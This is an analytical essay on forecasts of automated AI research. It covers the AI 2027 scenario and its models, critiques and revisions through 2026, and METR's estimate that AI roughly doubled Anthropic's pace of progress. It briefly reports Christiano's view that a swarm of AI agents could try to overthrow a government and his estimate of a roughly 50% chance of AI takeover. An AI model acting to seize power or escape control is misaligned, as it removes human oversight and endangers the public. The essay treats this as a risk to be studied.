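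The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They wanted it to be accurate, but they didn't expect the details to come true. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the team had given the particular goals the AIs develop in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

Scenarios built from likely steps tend to predict events too early. Suppose three steps remain, and each independently has a 40% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 and a 30% chance of taking 24. A scenario that gives each step its most likely length will end after 18 months. But the chance of finishing that soon is only about 6%, and the most likely total is 42 months.

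The authors also built a model to forecast when AI would reach the "superhuman coder" milestone, which is slightly higher than their later automated coder. One version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the length they thought such a coder would need. The other started from the date when AI would max out a set of AI research tasks, then added time for everything the tasks left out, such as working in a huge codebase or without quick feedback. Both assumed that AI would meanwhile speed up AI research. In the superexponential case, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last.

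### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection is that the superexponential curve reaches infinity at nearly the same date whatever time horizon it starts from.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and the required horizon is 2,000 hours. The curve reaches that horizon in 30 months if it starts from 15 minutes, and in less than 35 if it starts from 15 seconds. Giving today's AI a horizon 60 times shorter therefore delays the superhuman coder by only about five months, compared with about two years under ordinary exponential growth. In both superexponential cases the curve reaches infinity after 40 months, because that date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time.

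This is a serious problem for a method that is supposed to extrapolate from data. The measured horizon, which METR worked hardest to establish, hardly affects the forecast date, and the 10% was a judgement. This doesn't prove the curve wrong, and the equations for a software explosion in the standard model behave the same way when r exceeds 1. But a reader who doubts the 10% has very little reason to believe the date the curve gives.

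titotal argued that a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. He offered no replacement, because he thought any yearly forecast he made would also be shaky, and advised people to choose plans that would work across a wide range of outcomes. Lifland checked the critique for errors before it appeared. He had also revised the model in June 2025, which titotal agreed had dealt with some of the objections but not most of them.

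*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that its authors never told people to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence themselves. Lifland's own forecast supports this. The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his median was 2030 because he suspected that the model had faults he hadn't found. He has since said he was glad he made the adjustment. But an adjustment of that kind can't be checked either, and many readers of a "research-backed" scenario will have assumed that the research produced the date.

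### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025, the project published a replacement, the AI Futures Model. In this model, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, after which a feedback loop becomes the main driver of progress. Automation raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency), which allows more automation. The forecaster sets the level of effective compute at which AI can automate coding, initially with help from METR's time horizons.

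The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research before fully automating it. This was a revised assumption rather than a response to an event, although recent measurements had also looked slower. In April 2025, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* that OpenAI's newest models were on the faster curve the team had predicted. By late 2025, according to a reader's comment under *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Kokotajlo had noticed that a newer OpenAI model suggested a return to seven months per doubling.

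The fast trend then resumed, and in April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their estimates of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), mainly because of METR's revised task suite and results for three new models. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. They also gave a little weight to company researchers' repeated claims that automated AI research was close, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected it by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then.

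The table gives the median dates for the automated coder, except in the first row, where the milestone is the superhuman coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | – |
| Around New Year 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

By August 2026 Lifland's forecast had returned to where it started. He and Kokotajlo had used the same model throughout, but their forecasts were still more than two years apart, so the forecast shown on the model's website depended on whose settings it used. In January the AI Futures Project switched the default from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

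### Uplift and revenue

In August, Lifland and colleagues said time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the date.

Their favourite method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the part above 1. They assume that this contribution grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the contribution's doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

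The starting figures are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that AI's contribution rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the April figure was for an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months also reflects other researchers' opinions. METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029. Still, a fivefold cut in AI's present contribution delays the forecast date by only a year, and an automated coder's uplift is easier to estimate than its horizon.

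The other new method uses the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder, then uses this relationship to find the corresponding capability level. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

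Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because he chose the settings for each method himself and all three methods feed into the same model of how fast capability grows. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

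The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his date later to allow for undiscovered errors and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. The forecasters also changed the model so that a new algorithm helps only once someone has trained an AI system with it, the same kind of delay as Ord's generation time. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

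Until August, the forecasters had not made clear whether their dates allowed for government slowdowns. Their supporting documents implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The August dates assume no slowdown, so they are harder to compare with earlier ones.

### Grading the scenario

The project also estimates how fast events are moving relative to the *AI 2027* scenario. The pace was about 65% of the scenario's in the assessment it cited in April, and 70% to 90% in August, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Lifland and colleagues calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo noted that at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

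The scenario's qualitative predictions have a mixed record. Its early 2026 chapter was aptly titled "Coding Automation", and it put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, when the gap on Epoch AI's index was about four months. It wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026. It also described the leading company as secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but Lifland and colleagues don't think Anthropic or OpenAI is secure even against current AI agents. The largest numerical error was in how important the public would consider AI, which had not risen in the survey that Lifland and colleagues had chosen to track.

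The 65% average was much higher than the result for the most important measure, AI's uplift to research. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled the average up. One of the forecasters replied that company revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. But an intelligence explosion depends far more directly on uplift than on revenue. Part of the shortfall in uplift arose because the scenario started from an estimate of AI's help in early 2025 that the project later lowered.

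### The update of 10 November 2026

On 5 November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (80% of a doubling, 2^0.8, is about 1.74). *AI 2027* does not reach that level until five months later. As recently as August, they had judged that reality was moving more slowly than the scenario.

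A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress is a much larger effect than making staff 1.7 times faster. Even the most aggressive forecast from their August model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress a chance of less than 4%.

They responded with several simple extrapolations and a modified version of their model. The dates are for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
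|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift that each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
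| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The first four estimates could be too late because they leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, but they could also be too early. The second relies on staff reports of their own productivity, which the forecasters think may be too high. The fourth gives December if those reports are accurate and July if AI had brought no meaningful speed-up a year earlier.

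The filtered model's results call for more caution. Out of 1,000 futures simulated with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 40 reach 1.7 by November, and the filter discards nearly all the others. The remaining futures tend to be ones in which AI already has unusually good research taste, about equal to a median researcher's in September 2026, so superhuman research follows quickly. Filtering this way is right if the model's structure is sound and one of its rare futures came true. But when the model gives an observation a probability under 4%, its structure may well be wrong, and then the remaining runs aren't a good guide to what comes next. METR's figure could also be too high. At 1.3, the bottom of its range, the filter would keep a different set of futures, with slower progress.

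After weighing the results together, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They called for an urgent industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement, because they don't believe companies are on track to make such a system safe.

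They also wrote that they had hurried and that the modelling might contain errors, though they considered it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They asked readers for corrections. They had tried to find out why their August model failed, but called that analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no firm answer. Until they find one, their confidence in the conclusions must come from the simple extrapolations and their own judgement.

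### Others who moved their dates

Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had set out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* her naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year. It assumes that each gain in speed leads to another, which is the point in dispute. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures the same month. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. He thinks an uncontrolled swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily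 as they can, and hopes they will do better.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his mind most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) estimated that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within a couple of months. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, at which AI has suddenly become very good, because both reward enormous persistence in trying ideas that are within reach. The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking results, because a new training method may need weeks of expensive computing before anyone knows whether it works.

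Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He advised people to plan for both cases. He also thought others were correcting an old mistake. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose estimates several of these forecasters use, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

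The fact that so many people moved in the same direction is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they were mostly reacting to one report, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. They also talk to each other. Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her draft, and a co-author of *AI 2027* helped Patel with his research. Cotra and Christiano are married, according to Mother Jones. The magazine also reports that even most people who worry about extreme AI risk still think it is a few years away rather than a few months.

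### The sceptics

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because that may require data from fields where nobody can run quick experiments. METR didn't study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about it. This argument seems right, and it matters much more for the 35% to 65% forecast for top-expert-dominating AI than for the forecast of a superhuman researcher.

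He also disputes the 1.7 figure. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli expects that extra computing to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's own work. If each accounts for half of a doubling, AI's share is about 1.4-fold. He doubts the staff reports as well. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he suspects that few people there would agree. Finally, he notes that Google DeepMind's new models rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that DeepMind could hardly have caught up if having the best internal AI were now decisive, although he concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

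The technologist Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the starting point instead, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's curve or *AI 2027* implies. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, but this would stop progress from accelerating only if r is below 1.

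### Responsiveness or a weak model?

Forecasters should revise their dates as they learn more, and even large revisions can be legitimate. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027. Suppose he also gave a 15% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. By November he thought the latter more likely than not. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, half of the events that ever reach 50% must happen. Only 15% of events given a 15% chance happen at all, so at most 30% of them can ever climb to 50%. One such jump is unremarkable, but a forecaster who made them regularly would be giving early probabilities that were too extreme.

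Readers shouldn't be able to predict which way a good forecaster will revise next. In 2025 the project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, which counts in its favour. But all three revisions in 2026 went in the same direction. That could be chance, or the forecasters may have taken too long to accept the faster trend, which is roughly Mowshowitz's complaint. Tadepalli suspects the opposite fault, that people react more strongly to alarming news than to reassuring news.

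Some of the changes came from new measurements, such as the horizons published in early 2026. Others came from rebuilding the model, lowering a threshold after one impressive release, or choosing a new quantity to extrapolate. The largest change added three to five years to the model's output in December 2025, partly because its builders thought AI would give research little help before full automation. If METR is right about Anthropic, that view was mistaken within a year, and the earlier model was closer on this point. Because reconsidering one assumption can move the model's date by years, the model can show how its assumptions interact, but it can't support a forecast to the nearest year.

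The project publishes its probabilities, grades its own scenario and admits when an observation conflicts with its model, which few other forecasters do. Its latest forecast will also be easy to score unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, as the forecasters hope. In that case, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher and leave the forecast untested. Yudkowsky's forecast went untested for a similar reason, because it was conditional on funding of $100 million a year that he did not receive.

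## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The forecasters who changed their predicted dates in November 2026 were reacting to an estimate of how fast one company's models are improving. Researchers have made more controlled measurements, but on much narrower questions, such as how long a programmer takes to fix a bug. The evidence closest to the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, is the least controlled, and AI companies own nearly all of it.

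### Trials with programmers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. Each worked on a large open-source project they knew well, having contributed to it for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 39%).

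Afterwards, the programmers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A programmer who believes AI saved 20% of the time thinks the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it, so she overstates AI's effect on her speed by a factor of about 1.5.

The slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed today, because the models are long out of date and the programmers knew their code far better than a model could. The programmers also misjudged their own speed, which is more worrying because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating how much AI helps them.

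Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more programmers, and it published the results in February 2026. Returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with AI having no effect. METR thought both figures probably understated the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

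Participants' choice of which tasks to submit can bias a trial even when the randomisation works perfectly. Suppose a participant's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time she needs for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 25% of her time, but if she submits only the tasks it doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so randomised trials, the cleanest way to measure its effect, are getting harder to run.

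### Agents given a research question

Making programmers faster is still some way from automating research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the model could not have learned the answers from them in training. The papers' original authors then judged the agents' work.

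The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat of the test on one of the papers, using a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed held a view that fits these results, that AI would be better at carrying out research than at deciding what was worth doing.

Two papers are a very small sample, and somebody who has spent months on a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer. But unlike programming trials, the test checks whether an expert would accept the finished research. It also doesn't rule out a large speed-up. Research may go much faster if an agent does weeks of engineering and a person corrects its judgement along the way, even if the agent would have failed alone.

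### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI had sped up a whole company, and published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data.

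The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

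That interval accounts for noise in the data under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's estimate of a rough doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3, is an overall judgement about well-specified tasks. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text on uncutnews.ch, adds that team members disagreed and that this estimate was the view of most people who worked on the project.

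METR's estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an acceleration of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

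Mowshowitz thinks that these internal models settle whether capability jumped once with Claude Mythos or began rising faster. Judging by released models alone, it could have jumped once and then kept rising at the old rate. That would be weak evidence of a feedback loop, since one good idea can cause a single jump. The internal models make that reading hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

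When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This could be because Anthropic's early results understated how fast AI in general was improving. For example, if Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, while the industry's best models used to gain 13.6, the ratio is 1.9 against Anthropic's own past and 1.4 against the industry's. Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's released models came from catching up with its rivals. A company that moves from third place to first will improve faster than it used to, even if the frontier is moving at the same pace as before.

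METR suggests that the gap may also exist because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In that case, their models' scores exaggerate their earlier progress, and 1.4 is too low. The cause matters to forecasters because a speedup from catching up is temporary, while one caused by AI could continue.

AECI also consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. METR lists this as one reason its estimate may be too high, but it also found signs that AECI had sometimes understated the growth of AI's practical effects.

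### Ruling out training compute

METR says it is confident, based on Anthropic's figures, that the growth of the company's training compute had not accelerated. Faster growth could by itself have explained a steeper rise in scores, since companies have usually improved models by training them with more computing power.

Training compute could explain the extra progress only if it grew faster than it used to, because the old rate of progress already includes the effect of earlier compute growth. The regression that Cunningham and colleagues used implies about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If Anthropic used to gain 14 points a year, and AECI behaves like the public index, progressing 1.9 times as fast would take nearly 13 more points a year. For compute alone to supply them, its annual growth factor would have to be about seven times what it was before. An evaluator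 with access to the company's records would be unlikely to miss such an increase.

This doesn't rule out other spending as a cause, since Anthropic may have spent more on experiments, staff or data. Tadepalli disputed METR's reading, arguing that extra computing for experiments could explain about half of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by Imas and Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of it, though the analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI.

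A new training method could also have contributed. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. But reasoning models had already spread during the later part of METR's comparison period, so they can explain a change after October 2025 only if Anthropic got most of the benefit late.

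METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. The 1.9 figure is an average over the year up to October 2026, so forecasters who have multiplied it by 80% to get AI's contribution have combined numbers that cover different periods.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. However, researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. Agents that can do the engineering for a paper but cannot produce an acceptable one would fit that description.

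### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The gaps matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident, because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in, and Anthropic removed the analysis. Outsiders can check whether the published growth rates are plausible, at least for released models, but they have almost no way to check the finding about bottlenecks.

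Even the full evidence might not have settled the argument, because much of it could be read in several ways. According to uncutnews.ch, both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it would like. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information from METR too, and the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive subjects.

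METR's judgement deserves some weight because it is funded by donations and its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's interests are more complicated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress, but the same news gives regulators a reason to intervene.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies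 how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

This is a reasonable defence of hiding techniques. It is less convincing for hiding totals, such as the share of spending that goes on running AI researchers, because a rival would learn much less from them. Cunningham and colleagues need that share for their threshold.

### Twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. According to Infobae, METR also objected that making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

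The 2025 trial is another reason for caution, but if staff exaggerated by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers did, the figure would fall only from 12 to 8. The question itself is a more serious problem. Someone who now runs twenty small experiments in a day would never have attempted most of them by hand. If she counts the time they would have taken, she gets a very large number, even though the extra experiments may have been worth very little.

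METR reported a similar difference in May 2026, from a survey of 349 technical workers. Respondents estimated that AI made them about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR called such surveys useful but flawed, because people find it hard to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

Outside estimates of the speed-up at AI companies were also much lower than those of the companies' staff. In the spring, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that well-informed people at the company would put the gain closer to 1.5 times. These estimates cast doubt on how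 staff estimate their productivity, but they all predate the model behind the 12-fold figure, so they don't show how useful that model is.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten months, with four spent writing code, three planning and interpreting experiments, and three waiting for them to run. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the coding takes one month and the project takes seven, so research goes only 1.43 times as fast.

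Faster research speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on computing power. For simplicity, assume that half of AI progress normally comes from growing computing power and half from software research. If research goes 1.43 times as fast and computing power keeps growing as before, overall progress speeds up to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.43, or about 1.21 times its old rate.

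| What AI speeds up | Length of project | Speed of research | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 months | 1 | 1 |
| Coding, 4 times | 7 months | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| Coding, 12 times | 6.3 months | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| Coding, without limit | 6 months | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Coding, planning and interpreting, 12 times | 3.6 months | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Speeding up coding twelvefold instead of fourfold hardly shortens the project, because at fourfold coding already takes up little of the total time. With these numbers, no improvement in coding alone could produce the acceleration that METR estimated. AI would also have to speed up the thinking, reduce the waiting, or get more out of each unit of computing power. If it doesn't, other causes must account for more of the acceleration than METR guessed.

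The match between the last row and METR's 1.9 is a coincidence of round numbers. But the row does show that a 12-fold gain for every researcher and a doubling of overall progress could both be true, because three months of waiting are enough to reduce the first to the second.

The calculation's weakness is that it assumes people keep doing the same kind of project. When code takes less effort to write, researchers can choose projects that use more of it, or run several at once while they wait. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate this effect from Anthropic's own figures. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they used to. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output.

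In one such model, code and other work can partly replace each other, and coding makes up a fixed 40% of the value of a researcher's effort. If the other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3. In the project above, even code that took no effort to write raised output only 1.67-fold.

A reader of Kwa's note objected that research may need code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case the amount of useful code couldn't have risen eightfold, because people would soon run out of other work to combine it with. Either the bottleneck is less severe than in the ten-month example, or engineers are now merging a lot of code that adds little to the research. The totals don't show which is true. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

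### What Anthropic had said in August

METR published a second report on 5 November, reviewing Anthropic's August risk assessment. Anthropic publishes these assessments to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. Its best tests of research tasks were no longer useful because models were scoring close to the maximum.

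According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly claimed that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

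The public sentence was literally compatible with 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference mattered because, as Naam mentions, Anthropic treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a threshold. Cotra read METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

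In May, METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, the February edition, for not adequately supporting its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and wording that could sway the answers. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR now believes this has happened.

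McCandlish promised a further report within weeks, covering Anthropic's analysis of how fast its AI was progressing, how the company measured up against its safety policy, and new precautions.

### Figures the companies measure themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. If those models overestimate AI's role, the index will be too high, and a change in the rating model could move the index even if the research stayed the same.

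Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the share of research Claude does is a poor measure of how much it speeds research up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The last few per cent could also be the hardest to automate if they include deciding which projects to start.

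OpenAI also measures how long its agents run and how often people step in, but these figures don't measure the speed of research either. OpenAI has published nothing comparable to METR's before-and-after estimate.

Revenue is harder to inflate than a rating of one's own research, and its growth has also sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. However, neither OpenAI, which had been growing three- or fourfold a year, nor Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold, had sped up. Total revenue grew faster because Anthropic came to make up more of it. In spring 2026, Todd judged that it was too early to tell whether AI progress as a whole was accelerating.

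### Naam and the 16-minute task

Naam's objection to the time-horizon charts relies on data about real work at OpenAI and Google. In September, OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on real internal tasks of different lengths. Naam read the results as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. OpenAI released a longer series with a revised method in November, and Google published similar data for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

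In his second critique, Naam calculated that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tool failures. A common rule for converting a model's ECI score into a time horizon on METR's tasks gave horizons 33 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

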